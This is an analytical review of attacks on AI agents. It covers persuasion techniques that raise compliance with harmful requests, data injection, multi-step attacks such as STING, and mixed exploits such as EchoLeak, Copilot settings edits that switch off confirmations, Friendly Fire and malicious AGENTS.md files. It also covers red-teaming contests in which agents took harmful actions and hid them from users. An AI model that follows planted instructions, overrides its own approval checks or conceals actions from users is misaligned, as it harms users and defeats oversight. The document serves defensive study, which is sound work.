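Another objection is that the attacker, Cathedral, also used agents run by models, and those models could in principle have refused. They had a reasonable excuse not to, since Anthropic had invited the testing. But criminals also find models that will help, without any such invitation. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly broke into more than 100 business websites with agents powered by Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. So the values of the attacker's model matter, but the owner of a Langflow server can't choose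 that model, and if one model refuses, the attacker can try another.

The strongest objection is that a model may have written the faulty code, or reviewed and approved it, since developers now give models a lot of this work. The swap test can't detect this because it keeps the software fixed. To measure it, someone would need to have different models write the same harness, then count the flaws in each version.

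A missing login check in code written by a model is more likely to be an oversight, like those human programmers have long made, than a flaw planted on purpose. The model's values would fully explain a deliberate flaw, but for most oversights its skill at security probably matters more. A conscientious model might check its work more carefully and admit when it was unsure, which would help somewhat, but it could still miss the bug. Once the code ships, the model no longer influences it, and a better model helps only if someone asks it to review the code.

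Langflow also had a flaw near the boundary between attacking the machine and persuading the model. One of its features had a model write program code, and the software then ran that code on the server while checking it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-82* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.9, and version 1.9.0 fixed it. The model chose what to write, so its judgement could have affected what ran. But the software was only supposed to check the code at that step, and nobody had asked the model whether the code was safe to run.

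## How text leads a model to act for an attacker

An attacker can persuade a model in at least four ways. The model may misidentify the speaker. It may identify the speaker correctly but still give in to an argument or social pressure. It may act on false information, and so serve the attacker while doing its job properly. Or it may agree to a series of small requests that add up to something it would have refused as a single request.

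These attacks lead the model into different kinds of error. Forwarding the bank statements would have been right if the user had written the message asking for them, so the model was wrong about who wrote it. Paying a fake invoice would have been right if the invoice had been genuine, so the model was wrong about a fact. A model that gives in to pressure gives weight to something that shouldn't count. For example, it should refuse to explain how to make a dangerous drug even if everything the user says about themselves is true. When an attacker uses small steps, each action may be harmless on its own, and the model's error is to miss where they lead.

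Attackers can combine these. An email can forge its sender in one line and plead urgency in the next.

### Mistaking who is speaking

Tags in the prompt mark who is speaking, but a model may not rely on them. Ordinary conversations don't show whether it does, because a user's message has the user's tag and also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues therefore took web text from outside any conversation and wrapped the same passages in each of five role tags, including the user's tag and the tag for the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input, to detect which tag a passage had. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the tags affected those representations.

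When a text's tag and style conflicted, the style outweighed the tag. The model internally represented text that sounded like a user as the user's and gave it the user's authority. The text's position in the prompt, or a plain statement about who had written it, could also mislead the model. An attacker controls all of these cues, even without controlling the tags.

Text that poses as the model's own reasoning may be especially dangerous. A model can question a user's request, but it normally continues from its own conclusions, so it could act on a forged conclusion without going through the step at which it would have objected. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) mentions a cruder version, in which the attacker labels ordinary data as a system message.

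### Argument and pressure

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether seven principles for influencing people also work on models. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers, describes these principles in his book *Influence*. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on, for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each prompt 500 times for every combination of model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

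Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the principles. It rose for all seven:

| Principle | What the prompt relied on | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier answer | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
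| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

These figures overstate how often the models gave full instructions. A language model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and PsyPost reports that the percentages count compliance "in some capacity". A partial answer might name the ingredients but leave out quantities and temperatures.

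But compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some were very large. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with requests about one steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when a relative did.

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, so changes in wording that used none of the principles made more difference than most of the principles did. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the bare question, and it succeeded 47% of the time. The prompts that used authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all succeeded less often, so an attacker with one of those prompts might have done better to ask the question without a story. The experiment shows that social cues change a model's answers when the rest of the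 prompt stays much the same, but not that a persuasive story works better than a plain request. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how each prompt expressed the principle.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, in 28,000 conversations, and the persuasion principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That increase was more than twice as large as in the 2026 study, but the 2025 study also used an easier request, which was to insult the user. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

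*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a related technique on nine models, some of them newer. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for what they wanted all along. It isn't one of the seven principles, so the study was a follow-up rather than a replication. Each of the 60 questions asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a larger version of the request. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, but compliance fell by 15.5 to 23 percentage points on GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

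Jordan tested nine models, including all three that Meincke and colleagues tested, and the technique did not clearly raise compliance on any of those three. Haiku 4.5 became much less compliant, and the changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. A model that yields to one human persuasion technique may therefore resist another, which makes it hard to claim that models have a general weakness to social influence.

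The technique also worked only when the user wanted a judgement. Jordan tried it on six of the models using requests from public benchmarks, and many of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became less compliant. This is mildly reassuring, because an attacker usually wants an agent to take an action or produce something usable.

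In both studies the attacker is the user, so the studies are evidence about jailbreaks. A stranger whose text reaches an agent through an email can use the same social cues, but the model has another reason to ignore them, because the stranger has no right to ask it for anything.

### False facts

A model can read a fake invoice correctly and still pay it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more technical form of deception. An agent reads facts that a tool has established, such as who sent an email, mixed with text that anyone could have written, such as the body of the email. In agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates the tool's records, and the model mistakes the attacker's claims for facts from the tool.

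Choi and colleagues define the attack by comparing it with ordinary injection. Suppose a model receives instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*, and the attacker adds text *A* to *U*. After a successful instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* were part of *I*, whereas after a successful data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were part of *T*. In the case of data injection, the agent keeps working on the user's task, so someone who compares its actions with the user's request may see nothing wrong.

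The researchers demonstrated the attack on three web agents in use: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. While the agents were summarising reviews, a planted product review led them to click a button of the attacker's choice, which could be one that placed an order.

They also tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one scenario, the user asked for a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. In another, the agent accepted a malicious code change without examining it, because the description made it look as though the agent had already examined it.

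Human confirmation didn't prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click without saying what it would click. The coding agents explained their reasons, but the explanations repeated the model's mistake, so even a user who read them carefully would probably have agreed.

The models accepted even inexact imitations that a parser would have rejected, whereas a database can be tricked only by characters that its parser accepts as valid syntax. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on data in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web pages. Against agents protected by leading defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and injected data up to 50%. The 50% is a worst case, but the gap suggests that an agent can score almost perfectly on tests of injected instructions and still be easy to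 mislead with injected data.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack on web agents still works on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8.

False facts are a hard problem because an agent has to rely on much of what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If that is true, the agent should act on it, but an agent that accepts every such statement is easy to deceive, and one that rejects them all will turn down people who do have approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. This seems right for an agent that can't check what it is told. An agent that could look up the approval in the department's own records would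 do much better, as long as the attacker couldn't alter those records.

### Small steps

An agent will often refuse an outright request to carry out a fraud. An attacker may get further by presenting the fraud as a series of ordinary tasks, because the agent can judge each task on its own and never consider the whole.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, an automated attacker of this kind built at the Swiss university EPFL. One model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides a harmful task into stages. A second model talks to the target agent as that persona. Two more models judge whether the agent has refused and whether it has finished the current stage, and the attacker uses their feedback to decide what to try next. STING can try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns per plan.

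The researchers used 176 prompts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. The prompts cover 44 harmful behaviours, each worded four ways, though EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* calls them 176 scenarios. The benchmark's score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, using checks such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. It is not an attack success rate.

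| Target model | Score with a single prompt | Score with STING |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models, while the increase for Gemini 3 Flash was within the margin of error. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since Talokar and colleagues recorded STING's best result from up to ten plans. But extra attempts can't explain all of it. X-Teaming, an older method designed for chatbots, also used many turns and up to five plans, yet it scored lower than the single prompts on every model, so the quality of the plan evidently matters a lot.

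Meincke and colleagues tested commitment with a two-step version of the same approach. When the model first answered an easier, related question, compliance with the real request rose from 47% to 83%, the largest increase in their experiment.

An attacker needs a conversation for this, so a stranger who can place only one email in an inbox can't do it. That could change as agents correspond with outsiders and remember what was said. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes an agent's early exchanges could lead it to accept later requests that it would otherwise have refused.

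### Attempts outside the laboratory

In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, was sending instructions to AI agents (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The developer's agent had been making routine queries with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, instead of the usual answer, some queries returned a request to the agent for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which the queries needed.

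Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text, and described it as a security measure against suspected automated abuse. The company said a high rate of requests had triggered the measure and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

That explanation is incomplete, because the developer could also trigger the text with a single request, as long as the request was labelled as coming from the official tool. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account or computer. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer sent nothing back, there is no evidence that any agent did, and the company hasn't said whether it received any data.

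Checking who sent the text would not have helped an agent much here, because the developer's tests indicated that it did come from Alibaba Cloud's servers. An agent that complied would have made the mistake of believing that the service needed the information, or that a cloud provider is entitled to whatever it asks for.

*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found people on closed criminal forums developing, refining and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month and says that the tools hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint interprets this as attackers preparing. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but they are poor evidence that the tools work.

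Harm from direct conversation is better documented. According to EPFL, Meta admitted in June that attackers had used simple social engineering, with no malicious code, to get its AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts.

### Persuasion or misreading?

One might object that the word "persuasion" gives the model too much credit, because people are persuaded by reasons, while a model that mistakes a stranger's text for the user's has only misread a format. Ye and colleagues describe this confusion as a structural failure, not a decision by the model. Data injection also supports the objection, since the forged records contain no argument.

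But a clerk who pays a bill because of a forged letterhead has also misread a format, and people still say the forger deceived the clerk. The clerk chose to pay, and someone more careful might not have. An attack counts as "persuasion" in this sense if it works through the model's choice, whatever led to that choice.

Misread formats also can't explain every success. Meincke and colleagues kept their paired prompts similar in form, and the social cue still made a difference. In Jordan's experiment, the models responded to what the earlier request was about. In the control, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. The conversation had the same structure, but on all nine models this raised compliance less, or lowered it more, than first refusing a larger version of the request that followed.

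The wording of an attacker's text doesn't always make much difference to whether a model acts on it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other only made a request, such as saying that a reply would be welcome. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to either. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and to 49.8% of the others. The false claim raised the failure rate by only about four points, so most of the failures did not depend on it.

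A model can also respond to the content of a message without weighing reasons. Being someone's relative is no reason to be given instructions for making a steroid, and a model that weighed reasons well would ignore the relationship. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn such responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and favour their own group, and from later training that rewards agreeable answers. If so, a social cue can change a model's answer without the model treating it as a reason. The objection is therefore probably right that many of these attacks involve no real reasoning, but wrong that they all come down to misread formats.

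The two kinds of attack need different defences. The click attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser because Atlas gives the elements of a page random identifiers, which an attacker can't predict and so can't forge. That protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it wouldn't stop an agent from acting on a fake invoice in an email it has correctly identified as a stranger's, or from giving in to the real user who keeps asking.

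## Attacks that need both the model's consent and a software weakness

Many of the best-known compromises of AI agents are mixed attacks, which need both a choice by the model and a weakness in the software. Some steps in a mixed attack depend on what the model decides and others on how the software around it behaves, and the attack fails if any step fails.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3.

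Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

1. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections passed the email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the outsider's email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer.
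4. A second filter, which removed outside links from answers, missed one way of writing them.
5. The employee's program treated the address as an image and loaded it automatically.
6. A rule against loading images from unknown sites did not help, because an approved Microsoft service would fetch the address on request.

Only the writing of the answer depended on Copilot's model. The search, the link filter, the automatic loading and the approved service were ordinary software. The injection filter is harder to categorize because it was a classifier that mislabeled a text, much as a model might, although it did not select Copilot's actions.

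Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. They add that the patches reportedly included ways to keep outside messages out of its answers. All of these changes are to the program. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in use, but the only known theft was a demonstration by the researchers who found the flaw. Microsoft said that no attacker had used it.

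Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes it as "AI command injection". A 2026 Microsoft notice with the same title covers another leak from Copilot. Microsoft again classed it as command injection and fixed it without users having to do anything.

### GitHub Copilot and PandasAI

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers CVE-2025-53773, a flaw with a severity score of 7.8 that could let an attacker run code on the programmer's computer. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains the same kind of weakness in Visual Studio Code, a related editor.

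The editor saved each change the agent made to disk before asking the user whether to keep or undo it. It also reloaded its settings as soon as they changed. Text on a public web page could therefore mislead the model into editing the agent's own settings, and the edit took effect before the user could review it. Johann Rehberger, one of the people who found the flaw, showed that such an edit could switch off the requests for confirmation.

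The model had to make the edit, and the software had to let an agent rewrite its own restrictions. GitHub found that planted instructions could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, though models often did not follow them right away. It described the underlying confusion as something the editor "can't control", because users can connect it to many models, so the developers changed the editor instead. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now has to ask before it edits sensitive files, such as settings, or anything outside the project folder. Microsoft fixed Visual Studio in version 17.14.12, which users had to install.

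PandasAI is a programming library that lets people question their data in ordinary language. A model turns each question into code, and the library runs it. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) explains that the library treated the model's code as trusted by default. Researchers at NVIDIA got past the library's restrictions, showing that anyone who could type into the chat could run code on the computer behind it. This flaw is CVE-2024-12366.

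The attacker here is the user, as in a jailbreak, and the victim is whoever runs the server. The attack still needed the model to write the harmful code, so a model that wrote only data-analysis code would have stopped it. The developer, SinaptikAI, added a choice of three security levels, one of which turns the protections off, and released a sandbox. That left much of the repair to each user of the library. In 2026 VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI Chat Message code_executor.py CodeExecutor.execute code injection* recorded another flaw in the part of the library that runs code, affecting versions up to 3.0.0, and noted that the developer had not responded to the report.

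### Two cases without a bug

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack it called "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked Claude Code and Codex to check an open-source library for security problems. Text they had planted in the library's source code led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The AI Now Institute lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as affected.

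The model had to treat text from the library as a reason to run a command, and the software had to run that command without asking the user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked when the agents were in a mode that lets them approve their own commands, a feature the user switches on. In this mode the two conditions are linked, because an agent that has accepted the attacker's story about a command may well approve the command too.

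The demonstration on four models shows that current training failed in these cases. It can't establish AI Now's broader claim that nobody can fix this at the level of the model because models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. AI Now's practical advice is better supported, since much of it concerns the software. It recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It also doubts that human approval would help much, because busy people approve requests without examining them. Visual Studio Code's developers had a similar experience with a setting that approves every action. Users were enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", so the developers renamed it, which switched it off for everyone, and added a warning.

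The October 2026 case began with a real attack. Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat it as instructions for the project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company found a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent started in that folder, read the file and tried to install a known malicious package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but the researchers showed that a web page can save such a file in the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything.

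Forever points out that each half of this attack is harmless alone. A programmer normally controls the folder that contains AGENTS.md, and a text file from the web normally does nothing. The harness made the combination dangerous by giving a stranger's text the same authority as the user's own project notes. The model's mistake is more forgivable than in EchoLeak because following AGENTS.md is part of its job, but it could still have refused. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that in Forever's tests Codex obeyed in over 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. The two products have different harnesses as well as different models, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models.

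A harness could ask for the user's approval before it loads instructions from a folder that websites can write to, as operating systems already do before they run a program from the internet. Forever Security's claim that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents behaved as designed, therefore seems too quick. Forever also sells monitoring for agents, and Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that nobody has independently checked its figures, which include the claim that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

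| Case | What the attacker controlled | What the model had to do | Software weakness | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | One email | Put confidential details in a web address | Incomplete link filter and automatic image loading | Changes to Microsoft's servers |
| GitHub Copilot | Text the agent read | Edit the agent's settings | Edits took effect before the user's review | Updates that restrict such edits |
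| PandasAI | Chat messages | Write harmful code | The library trusted the model's code | Optional security levels and a sandbox, though a similar flaw followed |
| Friendly Fire | A library's source code | Run the attacker's program | The agent approved its own commands | No repair; AI Now advises against such use |
| AGENTS.md | A file in Downloads | Install a malicious package | The harness trusted the file because of its location | No repair; monitoring blocked the one known attempt |

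The model had to comply in all five cases, but all three vendor fixes changed the program. This doesn't show that the model matters less, because vendors issue notices mainly about products they can patch, and a company that makes its next model harder to persuade may never connect the improvement to a particular flaw.

### The arithmetic of two links

The chance that a two-step attack succeeds is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that the software then allows the action. Suppose a malicious email persuades a model 10% of the time, and 20% of installations have a software flaw that lets stolen data out (both numbers are invented). An attacker who sends one email to a randomly chosen installation has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of success.

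Halving either failure rate halves the attacker's chance of success, but a cut of a fixed size helps more on the link that fails less often. Reducing the model's rate from 10% to 5% lowers the attacker's chance to 1%, while reducing the software's from 20% to 15% lowers it only to 1.5%. The usual advice to fix the weakest link first can therefore mislead, because the attacker needs both to fail. The weaker link may still be the better one to work on, since the last few percentage points are often the hardest to remove. If a patch can reduce the software's rate to zero, the model's rate no longer matters for that attack.

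*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarises an experiment that tested defences for both the model and the software around it. In AgentWorm, a single malicious message led agents built on the OpenClaw framework to copy the attacker's text into their own startup settings and pass it on to other agents. Warnings to the model in its prompt reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best. A sandbox that blocked changes to the settings reduced it to zero. Matsuoka argues that defenders can reliably enforce limits on an agent's access, while defences that depend on judging what a text means may be incomplete.

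Multiplying the chance that one email persuades the model by the chance that the software is flawed underestimates the risk when the attacker can retry. Suppose the attacker sends 50 different emails to the same installation, each with an independent 10% chance of persuading the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The software doesn't change between attempts, so retrying helps only if the installation is flawed, in which case every email that persuades the model gets the data out.

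| Invented example | One email | Fifty emails to the same installation |
|---|---|---|
| Model persuaded 10% of the time, 20% of installations flawed | 2% | 19.9% |
| Model improved to 5% | 1% | 18.5% |
| Flawed installations reduced to 10% | 1% | 9.9% |

If the attacker sends one email, halving the model's failure rate reduces the chance of success as much as halving the number of flawed installations. If the attacker sends fifty, halving the model's failure rate barely helps, but halving the number of flawed installations still halves the attacker's chance. If the attack depended on a distracted user who approved one request in five, instead of a software flaw, each email would have a new chance of getting past both the model and the user, and at least one of fifty emails would succeed about 64% of the time.

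Repeated attempts at an injection are only partly independent. A model's answers vary randomly, but GitHub notes that Visual Studio Code keeps this randomness to a minimum, which makes a successful injection easier to reproduce. An attacker could then retry on their own copy until a text works, and send the victim only that text. The 10% chance that the model complies would rise towards 100%, and the victim would see just one email.

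An attacker can also reach many agents once each. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes researchers who examined files that company websites publish for AI models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names, and the first machine contacted them within an hour. If 10,000 agents each read one malicious text, the attacker can expect 200 successes at the probabilities above, and halving either probability halves that total. A better model therefore helps more against a widely published text than against someone who keeps attacking the same company.

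The second number in the multiplication must also be the chance that the software allows the action once the model has agreed to it. Testing the software separately may give a different figure. In the GitHub Copilot case, a confirmation prompt could pass every test and still fail in an attack, because the model's first action had switched it off. Matsuoka likewise warns that evidence for each link in an attack does not show that the probabilities stay the same when an attacker combines the links.

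### When the software compromise comes first

A chain can also begin in the software, if an attacker uses a compromised program to plant text that later misleads the model. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's AI Red Team demonstrated this in April 2026. The team used a compromised dependency (outside code that a project relies on) to write a malicious AGENTS.md file, which Codex then loaded as trusted instructions.

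An attacker who can already run code through a dependency may still gain by persuading the model. The dependency may run only briefly, or in an environment with few permissions, while the agent later works with the programmer's logins. The agent's changes may also attract less suspicion, because the programmer asked it to change the code.

Tool descriptions offer the same opportunity to someone who breaks into a tool server. An agent's memory does too, and Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an experiment that planted malicious records in the data that three kinds of agent searched. The attacks left the models unchanged and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the planted records made up less than 0.1% of the data.

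Patching the flaw that let an attacker plant text doesn't remove the text. Neither does installing a new model, although a better one might ignore it. In AgentWorm, text planted in the startup settings survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Filters could block the harmful command and still leave the text in place, so the agent could go on spreading it. The owner also has to restore the settings and rebuild the memory from records that the attacker could not have altered.

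### Is the distinction still useful?

So many attacks need both the model's consent and a software weakness that separating attacks on the machine from persuasion may seem to have little point. Constantin (2026) takes a similar view in *AI agent security*, presenting four attacks published in July 2026 as the same flaw. Friendly Fire further complicates the distinction because the software weakness it used was an intended feature. If any ability to act counts as a weakness, every successful persuasion of an agent is a mixed attack.

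Least privilege, the rule that an agent should get only the access its task requires, helps to distinguish these attacks from persuasion alone. An agent that answers email needs to send email, so the resignation letter sent by OpenAI's Atlas was a case of persuasion alone. An agent that reads a library's code to look for flaws does not need to run that code with full access to the user's computer, so Friendly Fire also exploited excess access. People will disagree about some cases because certain security tests require running the code, though testers can usually run it in a sandbox.

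The distinction is most useful for describing individual links in an attack, because it shows what a given defence can improve. In one of Constantin's examples, the security company Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could fake the click that starts a built-in task in Anthropic's Claude extension, such as reading the user's Gmail. Claude's extension never checked whether the click was real. In a model-swap test, a replacement model that ignored all text from strangers would still read the mail, because the harness would present the task as the user's request. Training the model against prompt injection would therefore not help, but checking the click would solve the problem. In Friendly Fire, either better training or a sandbox could reduce the attacker's chances.

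It also helps in interpreting attacks that fail. The security blog jankesec describes an attacker who planted instructions in a project's CLAUDE.md, a file like AGENTS.md that Claude Code reads. While reviewing the project's code, Claude identified the instructions as an attack and refused to make unauthorised changes. The project had also blocked Claude from committing changes by itself, and jankesec credits this block for the outcome. But Claude never tried to commit the changes, so the incident is evidence that the model resisted the attack but didn't test the block.

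## What red-teaming of agents has measured

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. People who red-team agents usually plant instructions where the agent will read them, then count how often it follows them. They report an attack success rate, either per attempt (the share of all attempts that worked) or per scenario (the share of test situations in which at least one attempt worked). An attacker who tries 200 times in every scenario and succeeds once in each has a success rate of 0.5% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

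### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran what was then the largest public red-teaming contest for AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated deployments, each with rules they had to follow. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant whose instructions gave the user's age as 14, so it would be illegal for the user to buy a gun.

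More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behaviour that the organisers had set as a target. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant text in the data it read, and planted text worked far more often:

| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
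| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These averages can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because 62,000 is only about 3.4% of that number. Participants also chose their own methods and targets, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference. Developers had spent years training models to refuse harmful requests from users, and had perhaps put much less effort into training them to ignore orders hidden in a log file or a web page.

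Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced violations for nearly all of them on most models. In 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

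### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as a shop's order system; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

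Each scenario began in the middle of a conversation. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The participant's goal was to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave a final answer with no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because users tend to read the final answer and not the long record of tool calls behind it. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored the final answer, and the attack had to pass both checks.

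Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were close to Opus, at 1.0% and 1.3%. The range was wider when counted by scenario, with participants compromising Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus in 13.

These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because they count only the attempts in which the agent also hid the action in its answer. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. Opus hid it in about a quarter of its cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official rate. A user who noticed might be able to undo the damage in some cases, for instance by reopening the unread message,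 but could not undo a payment or a leak.

The choice of denominator matters almost as much. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. The successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. The published rates are based on all attempts.

Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions and so looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, the artificial feel of the other scenarios may have raised their success rates. Some models departed from the overall pattern. For example, attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use, nearly double the rate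 in tool use.

#### Attacks that travel

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually beat weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba and one of the easiest targets, never worked on Opus.

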